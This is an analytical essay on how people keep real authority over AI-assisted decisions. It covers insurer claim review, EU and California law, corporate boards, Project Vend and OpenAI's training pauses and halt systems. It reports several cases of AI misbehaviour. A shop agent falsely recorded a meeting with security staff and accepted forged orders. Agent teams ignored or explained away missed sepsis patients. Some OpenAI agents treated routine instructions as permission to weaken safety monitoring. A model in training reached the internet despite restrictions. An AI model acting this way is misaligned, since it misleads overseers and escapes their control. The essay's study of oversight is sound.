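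The case was set for trial on November 30, 2027, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and the two plaintiffs named in that filing still had to ask the court to let them represent other patients. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### What carries over to AI advice

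PxDx applied a fixed list, so someone could check the list once and know how the system would treat every claim. If the list left out a diagnosis that justified a vitamin D test, a doctor could add it and correct thousands of future decisions. An AI system that reads each patient's file and recommends a result has no such list to check, so signing its recommendations in batches would be harder to defend than signing PxDx's, unless the company had tested the system thoroughly.

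An AI system might also make better recommendations than PxDx. It could have used van Terheyden's test result, which PxDx did not. Fewer claims would then be wrongly denied, but a doctor who signed 50 recommendations in a minute would contribute no more to the decisions than before.

According to the former employees, Cigna's doctors didn't look at the cases, so they formed no judgment that the software could distort. The Cigna case is therefore not evidence of automation bias, which the experiments with doctors and radiologists found in people who looked at a case and gave too much weight to the machine's answer. Training Cigna's doctors to be more sceptical of software would have achieved little unless Cigna also gave them time to read the cases.

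Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared. Cigna denies that they had any incentive to refuse claims, but a doctor who opened every file would have cleared far fewer cases. These working conditions could easily recur with AI, because any company that buys it to save labour will be tempted to measure its reviewers in the same way.

### Review time per decision

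The average time available for each decision is

t = H/N,

where H is the total hours that reviewers have and N is the number of decisions. If AI multiplies N by ten and H stays the same, the average falls by nine tenths, however good the reviewers are.

If a proper review of a refused claim takes five minutes, reviewing 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full-time for two months. In the 100 hours they spent, Cigna's doctors could have properly reviewed 1,200 claims, or 0.4 percent of the total.

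A company in this position can hire more reviewers, let fewer decisions through, or review a sample. If 10 percent of denials were wrong, a random sample of 1,200 would probably estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points. By spending the same 100 hours on that sample, Cigna would have learned that it was wrongly refusing about 30,000 claims. But a sample spread evenly over 50 procedures would include only 24 claims for each, so it could easily miss a problem that affected a small share of claims for one procedure.

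Sampling also leaves the other 298,800 patients without a human decision. This may be acceptable if the aim is to keep the system accurate and the company can correct the rule for everyone once it finds an error, but it is not if each patient has a right to a human decision.

The same arithmetic applies to boards. Suppose the pump company's board meets six times a year for four hours each time and considers 48 proposals a year, which gives it 30 minutes for each. If managers use AI to prepare 480 proposals of the same quality, the board has three minutes for each. It could still spend half an hour on each proposal if it delegated 432 of them, but it would have to choose which 48 to review before studying them, perhaps using the same software.

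### California's rule on medical necessity

*California SB 1120* (2024) allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, to deny or modify a request for care because it is medically unnecessary. This requirement predates the bill. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists it under existing law, and the patients suing Cigna rely on the earlier version.

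SB 1120 added rules about software that took effect on January 1, 2025. DLA Piper (2024) explains that no AI system, algorithm or other software tool may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The decision must also draw on the patient's own medical information and can't rest "solely on a group dataset". The rules cover simple software as well as AI, so Cigna's argument about what to call PxDx would not help it much. Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* reads the law as covering retrospective review, so the fact that PxDx reviews bills after treatment would not help Cigna much either.

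The requirement to use the patient's own information is the more valuable protection, because a regulator can check, for example, whether the doctor opened the file. If a rule said only who must decide, an insurer could comply by collecting signatures. The information requirement could still fail if an AI system summarised the file and the doctor read only the summary, as some company directors do with their board packs.

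The law still lets software approve claims without a doctor's review, which makes sense because a wrong approval costs the insurer money but doesn't leave the patient with a bill. As a state law, it also may not apply to plans in which employers pay their workers' health costs themselves, because the federal Department of Labor regulates those plans.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's rule covers more kinds of decision but applies only to AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. The developer must supply such a system in a form that lets the people overseeing it do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

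- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly beforehand, partly because technical standards were late. National Law Review gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14 will apply even later to AI built into products such as medical devices.

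Article 14 mainly concerns what the system allows reviewers to do. A developer could provide clear explanations, a warning about automation bias and a working override, and the company using the system could still give each reviewer 50 cases a minute. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's focus on developers for neglecting how design and working context cause the bias. Making reviewers aware of the bias is also a weak remedy, since planted errors misled even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial.

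The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". A regulator could reasonably read support as including time, though the provision doesn't mention time.

Article 14 generally requires that overseers be able to reject an AI system's output, but not that they confirm it. But when AI identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. There are exceptions for some police, migration and border work.

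The AI Act would probably not cover PxDx, since its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The lawmakers were concerned with systems that infer their own answers. But a reviewer with 1.2 seconds per case is no better able to question a fixed rule than to question an AI recommendation.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does cover simple software. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, but in the first two cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

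The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by adding a person to sign each decision. European data protection regulators limited this option in 2018 guidelines, which require more than token human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a harder version of the problem, in which the software and the human belonged to different companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

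The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA calculated its scores.

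This is the legal idea closest to real authority. The lender kept the formal right to grant the loan, but the court looked for the decision at the earlier stage where the outcome was settled. But the court didn't say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for this to apply, and a lender that nearly always follows a score may still be checking it, like the attentive board described earlier.

### Why most board decisions fall outside these rules

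All these rules protect people from decisions about them, or from harm to their health, safety or rights. They don't cover the pump company directors' decision on whether to buy a rival for £400 million. That decision involves no claim for medical care and no automated judgment about an individual, and valuing acquisitions is not among the AI Act's high-risk uses. The directors could approve the purchase in 1.2 seconds without breaking any of the three laws, though they would struggle to show they had met their duty of care.

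Some board decisions do involve assessing individuals. If an AI system ranks candidates for chief executive, it assesses people for a job, which the AI Act treats as high-risk and Article 22 of the GDPR may also cover. Closing a factory is a borderline case. A system that compares plants by cost is not assessing any particular worker, even if thousands of people lose their jobs as a result. If it then selects which employees to dismiss, the rules on employment apply.

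The lack of legal protection for acquisitions is reasonable, because shareholders chose the directors and can replace them, while van Terheyden had no say in who signed his letter. A board could still apply the tests to its own reserved matters, and they would reveal different weaknesses in the pump company's purchase.

California's rule against relying only on group data would require the directors to look at the rival itself. A valuation based on what similar companies sold for would not be enough, because the largest customer's right to cancel appears only in the rival's own contracts. Under the SCHUFA test, the step to examine would be the AI system's first search of the market, because the system's rejections were final in practice even though the board had reserved the decision on every large acquisition for itself.

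Article 14 would require the directors to understand the system well enough to disregard its valuation, and they can't understand it that well if they have never seen the discount rate. If the "necessary support" in Article 26 includes time, a board with three minutes for each proposal wouldn't have that support, even if its members were well trained.

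## AI that runs operations: Project Vend and the AI developers

A director with only three minutes for each proposal can still vote no, but when an AI system runs operations, most of what it does never reaches a director as a proposal. It orders stock, answers customers and assigns work, and people find out afterwards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried this in a small shop, and AI developers now similarly hand over much of their own work to AI systems.

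### A shop run by Claude

In spring 2025 Anthropic let an AI agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that staff nicknamed Claudius, run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers, nearly all of whom worked for Anthropic. People did the physical work. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. The agent didn't know that they also acted as its wholesaler.

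The shop lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid. It did not accept an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also gave people discounts just for asking. When an employee questioned a 25 percent staff discount in a shop whose customers were almost all staff, the agent announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it resumed within days.

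Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run a shop, though it thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the faults. One episode was harder to explain. On March 31 the agent referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. When employees objected, it tried many times to email Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting with the security staff that had never taken place. An agent's own records may therefore be an unreliable basis for supervising it.

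### An AI chief executive

The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much better business. The agent had moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and it now had constant access to what it had paid for each item. The shop grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

Anthropic also gave the agent a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. It had the title of chief executive, set sales targets and required its approval for all financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. But Seymour Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of a sale, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic suspects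 that the shop made money despite Seymour Cash. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. The shop benefited more from a simple procedure that required the agent to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting them.

People kept control of purchases because the agent had no means of paying for anything, and no message could change that. This gave them a real power to approve purchases, but it didn't cover refunds, credits or promises. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shop agent tried to hire an employee as a guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the pay was below California's minimum wage, so a person again had to step in.

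These models are old, and current ones would probably run a shop better. But the bankruptcies in the simulated software company suggest that current models may still be unreliable.

### Knowing whose orders count

Some employees tested whether the agents could identify who had authority over them. During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, one employee got the shop agent to accept, without evidence, that a whole part of Anthropic had voted for the same name. The agent eventually announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive, and the people running the project had to reverse this. In a later newsroom trial, the agents accepted forged board documents.

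A board's final authority therefore has little effect if the AI system it governs can't recognise the board. A human manager who receives a strange resolution can telephone the company secretary, but an agent that receives orders only as messages has to judge them by their wording, which a forger can copy. Suppose the pump company's directors tell their AI system to stop buying parts, and an impostor tells it to carry on. The system needs a way to identify the directors that doesn't depend on the text, such as an approval that only their accounts can give.

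An agent can correctly identify the sender and still misjudge what the sender has allowed. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

### How small actions commit a company

Bad advice does little harm if the directors refuse it, because advice has no effect on a company until somebody acts on it. But a system that coordinates work changes what the company owes, and to whom, before the directors have considered anything.

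Suppose the pump company's board must approve every investment above £5 million, but an AI system can sign supply contracts worth up to £100,000 each. To prepare for a new model of pump, the system signs 100 contracts, each with a £30,000 cancellation fee. Managers then ask the board to approve a £20 million factory to make the pump. The directors estimate that the factory would earn £18 million at today's value, after paying its suppliers. Without the contracts, they would refuse, because the factory would lose £2 million. But refusing now would cost £3 million in cancellation fees, so building the factory is cheaper.

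In general, a board should reject a project whose value to the company, V, is below zero. If earlier actions have created cancellation costs of k₁, k₂ and so on, which add up to K, rejecting the project is better only when

V < −K.

K measures how far those actions have narrowed the board's choice, and it can be large even when every k is small. Each contract in the example is worth 2 percent of the board's £5 million limit, but together they are worth twice the limit, so capping the value of each contract would not cap the total.

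Managers can leave a board with no real choice in the same way without any software. But a manager who wanted 100 contracts would usually need help from buyers, lawyers and the finance department, and one of them might ask whether the board had approved the factory. If an AI system does all their jobs, those people have no chance to object.

Mistakes also accumulate over a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) observes that models built for long tasks are persistent, which gives them more opportunities to do something unwanted. If each action has a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong, a run of 1,000 independent actions has a 63 percent chance of at least one error. OpenAI let some staff use such a model, but paused their access after seeing new kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed.

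### Teams in which no agent is responsible

Companies often divide a large job among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents, a project manager and eight programmers. Each arrangement ran about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No software could meet both targets on the test group of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Even treating only 27 of those at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost target.

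The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent, or 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the agents built software to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from the same team's results on another task.

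Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for somebody else, which psychologists studied in bystanders to emergencies in the 1960s. Each programmer worked on its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished software on real data. When agents in teams saw that the software was missing patients, they ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent more often than single agents did. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84 percent of the single agents' average advantage on sepsis but only 16 percent on news. Both figures are statistical associations, because the researchers observed these behaviours and didn't assign them.

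They also tried several remedies. The table shows each remedy's average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Safety lead only | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document only | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

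One of the eight programmers, the safety lead, was responsible for the safety of the whole system and was allowed to change any file. The project manager also wrote a safety document, which set requirements for the whole system, before dividing up the work. Using both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable remedy, though it closed only part of the gap on the news task. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

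In another set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams that had an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent did. For most of the other models, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller to begin with.

The safety lead corrected programmers that ran on the same model it did, so a shared model doesn't by itself make supervision useless. Seymour Cash also ran on the same model as the shop agent, but it was mainly pursuing revenue, whereas the safety lead had a clear duty to protect patients and the power to fix what it found. However, the study covers only Claude models, and its standard of success is what one agent would have done alone, which may not be the standard a board would want.

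No human took part in the work, so the agents decided how many missed patients to accept for a given saving. When two targets conflict, whoever builds the system decides which one takes priority. A hospital's board could easily leave that choice to its software by setting both targets and assuming it had made the important decision.

### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the code the company added in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a September post about the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings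 by Anthropic's own models.

People at Anthropic increasingly direct the work and review the results instead of writing code line by line. They still choose the goals and have the right to reject what Claude produces, but they can't read everything as closely as before, because their reviewing time hasn't grown 45-fold. Presumably, automated tests and other AI systems do most of the checking, and people look at what those flag. That may be a sensible way to produce software, because many errors show up when a program runs. It is less reassuring for research, where a plausible but wrong conclusion can affect the next project before anyone finds the mistake.

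### OpenAI's pause

On September 20, 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training reached the internet despite restrictions meant to keep it offline. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and training continued for another two and a half hours.

OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

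People used this reserved power, unlike the British monarch's power to refuse a bill. OpenAI announced three pauses between July and September 2026: one in staff access to the long-running model, a two-week pause in some training, and the September halt. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says the September halt hurt it competitively and argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals.

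Monitoring for problems costs money even when nobody halts anything. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of its computing. If that applied to all of the company's computing for a year, it would equal 73 days of computing, far more than an 11-day pause. The real share is probably smaller, since the monitoring may not cover everything.

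Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example in August, arguing that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. That may be true, but a company that never pauses its systems may also be missing problems or unwilling to accept the losses from a pause. Outsiders can't tell which from its record alone, just as they can't tell whether a board that approves every recommendation has reviewed them carefully.

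The September pause is some evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that competition will push companies to give up strict oversight, since OpenAI stopped its most valuable work while its rivals carried on. But the company doesn't seem to think it can keep doing this alone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and they want developers to share the same safety standards.

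### The time between noticing and stopping

OpenAI already had a procedure for suspicious activity when the September breach happened. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting such activity, and staff must pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. After the September alert, the run continued for five times the 30 minutes that staff are allowed.

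OpenAI now has a faster way to carry out a decision to stop a model. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, the models stop too. This is a good design because a halt that depends on working equipment is most likely to fail in the emergencies that require it.

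However, the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the agent. Under the August procedure, that decision can come up to an hour after detection. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour, and three or four more before Control Room stopped it. Making the switch faster would hardly change the total. The company would prevent many more actions by shortening the time people need to work out what an alert means, or by pausing the agent while they do so.

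OpenAI is also moving from halting training towards requiring approval for it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue certain kinds of training on their most advanced models. If nobody writes the document, the training doesn't go ahead, so inaction becomes safe. But the approval is only as good as the assumptions behind it. OpenAI's argument for the September run assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and the monitoring detected it.

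### What a halt leaves unfinished

An AI developer that halts a training run mostly loses time, because it can usually restart the run. Halting a system that coordinates a business is more complicated. Suppose the pump company's directors halt their system just after it has cancelled a steel contract and just before it signs a replacement. The factory runs out of steel even though the halt worked as intended. The company also remains bound by the 100 supply contracts the system signed, because switching off the software doesn't cancel them. Somebody has to know what the system was doing when it stopped and be able to finish or reverse it by hand.

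These costs also affect whether directors will use the power at all. Suppose they think there is a 20 percent chance that the system is ordering the wrong parts, which would cost £300,000 a day, and that halting it would cost £100,000 a day in lost production. Letting it run costs £60,000 a day on average, so they leave it running despite a one in five chance that something is seriously wrong. If p is the probability of a fault, D the daily damage it would do and H the daily cost of halting, a halt is worthwhile only when

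p > H/D.

Here the directors would have to be more than 33 percent sure. If they could block only new orders, at a cost of £20,000 a day, they would need to be just 7 percent sure, and could stop the ordering while someone checked the parts.

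## Proposals for making the human decision effective

Lawyers use the term human "in the loop" for a person who monitors an AI system's output and can reject it or shut the system down. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes this approach. *AI and Strategic Decisions* (Mozzarelli and Schneider, 2026) argues that it is inadequate for strategic decisions such as mergers, and that directors should be "in command" instead.

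### From "in the loop" to "in command"

Their argument depends on how fully people can specify a decision in advance. Screening payments for money laundering follows a protocol, a set of criteria fixed beforehand, so a reviewer can check whether the machine applied it. No protocol settles whether to buy a rival or whom to appoint as a director. The data may leave out something important, such as whether two directors can work together. An AI system could then calculate perfectly and still recommend the wrong choice, and the reviewer would have no protocol to check the recommendation against.

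Company law deals with this uncertainty by regulating how directors decide. It makes them liable, calls for some of them to be independent, and has them deliberate as a group and keep minutes. These controls affect people but not software, so they cover less of a decision as software makes more of it. The human reviewer has to make up for the lost controls alone and at the last moment. Mozzarelli and Schneider compare this to a self-driving car that hands control back to the driver just before a crash.

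The claim about accuracy is the weaker of the two. Directors also decide without full information, and software that is worse at mergers than at payments may still judge mergers better than they do. The paper also describes AI as confined to narrow tasks, which is no longer true of language models. But the claim about legal controls holds however good the software becomes. Cigna's medical directors showed that reviewers with full authority can add little if they have no time to review.

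Mozzarelli and Schneider propose that directors stay in command and use AI as a tool to improve their own judgment. Designers would build the tool around how people think, which the paper calls the ergonomics of the algorithm, and around the duties company law imposes. The proposed test is whether a decision made with AI is legally equivalent to one made without it. A director can ask a finance chief why she chose a discount rate, have her recalculate it and hear a colleague disagree with her, so an AI tool should allow the same questioning, recalculation and disagreement. If it can't, Mozzarelli and Schneider would exclude it from the decision. They reject a general ban because people would ignore it. In a survey they cite, more than a quarter of 14,000 workers used AI at work, and 55 percent of those did so without formal approval.

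They concede that nobody has yet written the detailed criteria, so a board can't adopt their proposal as it stands.

### Strine's questions and South Africa's code

In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Leo Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, says every director should be able to explain how the company uses AI to make money. A bank's directors, for example, should see the lending system at work from both the loan officer's side and the customer's. He cites Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a warning. Enron insured itself against a fall in its own share price through entities funded almost entirely with its own shares. Respectable directors missed the flaw because nobody made management explain how the protection would work if the company needed it.

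Strine also wants a board committee that specialises in the company's industry, because audit committees are already overloaded and consist mostly of financial experts. He says directors should ask themselves whether they are willing to learn what they need to know about AI, and some should leave if they aren't. They should also use AI to test their preliminary decisions, and give employees a safe way to object to how the company uses it. He presents these proposals as lessons from experience and doesn't test them.

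The Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (2025) recommends that boards approve a framework separating the powers they keep from those they delegate. Boards should also ensure that the company plans and tests its recovery from technology failures, and that people can oversee and override AI to a degree that matches the risk. The code applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), and no South African law expressly requires boards to oversee AI. King V leaves each board to decide what counts as an adequate override, so a company could comply with one that nobody has time to use.

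### What boards have done so far

In a survey by Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, 49 percent of directors said their boards were reviewing which decisions should stay human. *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices* (Pantelides, 2026) describes the survey, which covered 405 people at companies with revenues above £50 million in Britain, the United States, the Nordic countries and the Middle East. Some respondents were chief executives and finance chiefs, so the term "directors" is slightly loose.

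Chandler (2026) reports in *AI in the Boardroom* that another 34 percent of respondents had discussed the subject without formally proposing any change, and 15 percent had left it to management. Pantelides told Chandler that most boards won't delegate decisions on acquisitions, strategy, leadership, culture or crises. But a board can review the question for years without writing anything down. OnBoard (2026), another seller of board software, surveyed 531 governance professionals and found that 63 percent of boards had no formal policy on using AI. Justice Lee had asked for such a policy in the Star case. Only 6 percent had an enforced policy that required signatures and reviews.

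Boards can choose from several practical measures, though the evidence for them is uneven. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on overseeing AI is either theoretical or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

### Reserved matters with cumulative limits

A list of reserved matters usually sets a limit for each transaction, and none of the pump company's 100 small supply contracts reached it. A second limit could cap the total cost of cancelling everything connected with a project the board hasn't approved. Set at £250,000, it would have stopped the system after eight contracts.

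The list should also describe decisions by their effects, so a board that reserves decisions to cut capacity should reserve the choice of which factory to close as well.

Cumulative limits address the problem that contracts small enough to pass a per-contract limit can add up to a large sum. Their main drawback is the bookkeeping, because somebody has to assign each contract to a project. If the AI system does this, it can get around the limit by mislabelling a contract, so finance staff should check a sample.

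### A view recorded before the AI's

Directors who see an AI recommendation first may build their own view around it. To prevent this, each director can read the papers and write a short note before opening the AI's summary. For a proposed purchase, the note might give the highest price she would pay, her main doubt and how sure she is.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the reading order matters. The study showed 278 people real customer reviews of four Amazon products and an AI summary that was either favourable or unfavourable. People who read the summary first moved their opinion of the product towards it by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Those who had already read the reviews moved by about 0.4. The reviews had much the same influence whether people read them first or second. Participants called the reviews more helpful than the summaries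 and often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them. Choosing a dog lead for a friend is a much smaller decision than buying a company, but the result supports reading the board pack before the summary.

A trial with doctors suggests the opposite. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports how 70 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who formed their own view first scored 82, a difference that could be due to chance, but the first group did about 9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI scored at least 87 percent by itself, so the trial provides little evidence about protection from bad advice. The AI could also see the second group's answers, and its supposedly independent analysis seemed to follow them. Directors should therefore keep their notes away from the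 system.

Recording a director's view also offers little protection if the director holds it weakly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved puzzles and then saw an AI answer. When the two answers differed, people who were least sure of their own switched 82 percent of the time, while those who were most sure switched 36 percent. The sample is small, but the result suggests that reading the material matters more than recording a view.

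The notes take each director perhaps half an hour per decision. If the AI is usually right, the notes may also make some decisions slightly worse, so they suit a few large decisions better than routine ones.

### A second source

A second source helps when management has left something out, as at Star, or when one AI system has repeated the same assumption in every document, but it has to be independent of both management and that system. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, acknowledges that agreement among configurations from one model family is not independent evidence. Agreement between two different models is not independent evidence either if both read the same management summary.

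If two sources each miss 20 percent of serious flaws and their misses are unrelated, 4 percent of the flaws get past both. If the second source instead misses half of the flaws the first one missed, 10 percent get past both. A board can reduce this overlap by giving the second source original records, such as customer contracts, instead of the first source's forecast.

The second source could be a valuer, an engineer or another AI system. In *AI in the boardroom: the personal liability of the board* (Davison, 2026), Elani Vogel, a senior manager at the South African firm Loxton Forensics, recommends that human experts validate an AI system's output before directors rely on it. But if those experts work for the managers who made the proposal, they are a check only on the software, not on the managers.

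Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, expect AI to give directors information that doesn't come through management. They also expect directors to spend much more time preparing, contrary to software vendors' promises, because companies that gave their directors more information have reported that preparation took much longer. Directors who investigate everything may also start doing the managers' jobs. A board can limit both problems by asking the AI one question, such as whether the demand forecast is sound.

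### Protected time

A board can prepare more for each decision only if it has fewer decisions to make. It can set minimum reading and discussion times for each reserved matter, and postpone or delegate any matters that don't fit in the time available.

The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* offers some support for giving directors enough reading time. Experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were under time pressure, and those with more professional experience relied on it less. Reading time alone, however, won't make an inexperienced director a good judge.

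Some boards could find the time without adding meetings. In the Board Intelligence survey, 41 percent of directors said their board spent at least half of its meeting time reviewing past performance. Some of that is necessary oversight, but directors could read routine results beforehand and discuss only the surprises.

### Planted errors and logged overrides

Planted errors can test whether directors would notice a bad recommendation, which none of these measures shows. The company secretary takes an old proposal, changes a few facts in the AI's analysis and asks the directors to review it. Old proposals are safer than live ones, where an undetected planted error could affect a real vote. A board that catches only half of such errors has about a 3 percent chance of finding all five in a set. King V recommends that the company secretary have open access to the board but remain at arm's length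 from it, which makes the secretary a suitable person to hold the answers.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a similar procedure for scientific work. One step compares reviewers who have been told to look for errors with reviewers who haven't. This comparison matters for boards because directors who expect a test will read more carefully than usual. Researchers have tested doctors with planted errors, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers at AI developers.

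A log of real decisions adds evidence by recording the AI's recommendation, the directors' earlier views, the decision and the reason for any override. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends judging oversight by the quality of overrides, near misses and whether reviewers could have changed the result. Reviewers also need protection when they disagree with the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises companies that measure throughput, as Cigna did with its scorecards, to ensure that overriding the AI does not harm a reviewer's career.

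The log creates a legal risk for directors, because a stockholder's lawyer may read it. A director who recorded a serious doubt and then voted yes without resolving it will have created evidence against herself. That risk is uncomfortable, but it also gives directors a good reason to resolve their doubts before they vote.

### Halts, manual work and identity

When an AI system coordinates work rather than only advising, people need to be able to step in while it runs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone, and that some of its actions can't be undone.

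A company should therefore rehearse a halt. Staff stop the system without warning, time the halt, list the tasks left unfinished and complete them by hand. By rehearsing, the company would find out whether its own halt works. The failure of OpenAI's automatic shutdown doesn't show how often halts fail elsewhere.

Longer periods without the system are meant to keep people able to plan and to notice when a plan is wrong. The colonoscopy studies' results conflict on whether AI erodes skill, so a company should start with a day or two a year and compare its staff's plans with the system's. Output will be lower on those days.

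To guard against forged instructions like those in Project Vend, important orders should come through accounts that only the directors can use. Two directors might have to confirm any increase in the system's limits. Stopping the system should be much easier, because halting it by mistake usually does less harm than giving it permission by mistake.

### A manufacturer with an AI planner

Suppose a British maker of commercial ovens has two factories, 600 employees and £120 million in yearly sales. An AI planner forecasts demand, schedules production and orders materials. The board of six directors adopts this list.

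| Matter | Planner alone | Managers | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply contracts | Up to £50,000 each and £1.5 million a week | Up to £1 million each | Above £1 million |
| Total cancellation costs for an unapproved project | Up to £100,000 | Up to £250,000 | Above £250,000 |
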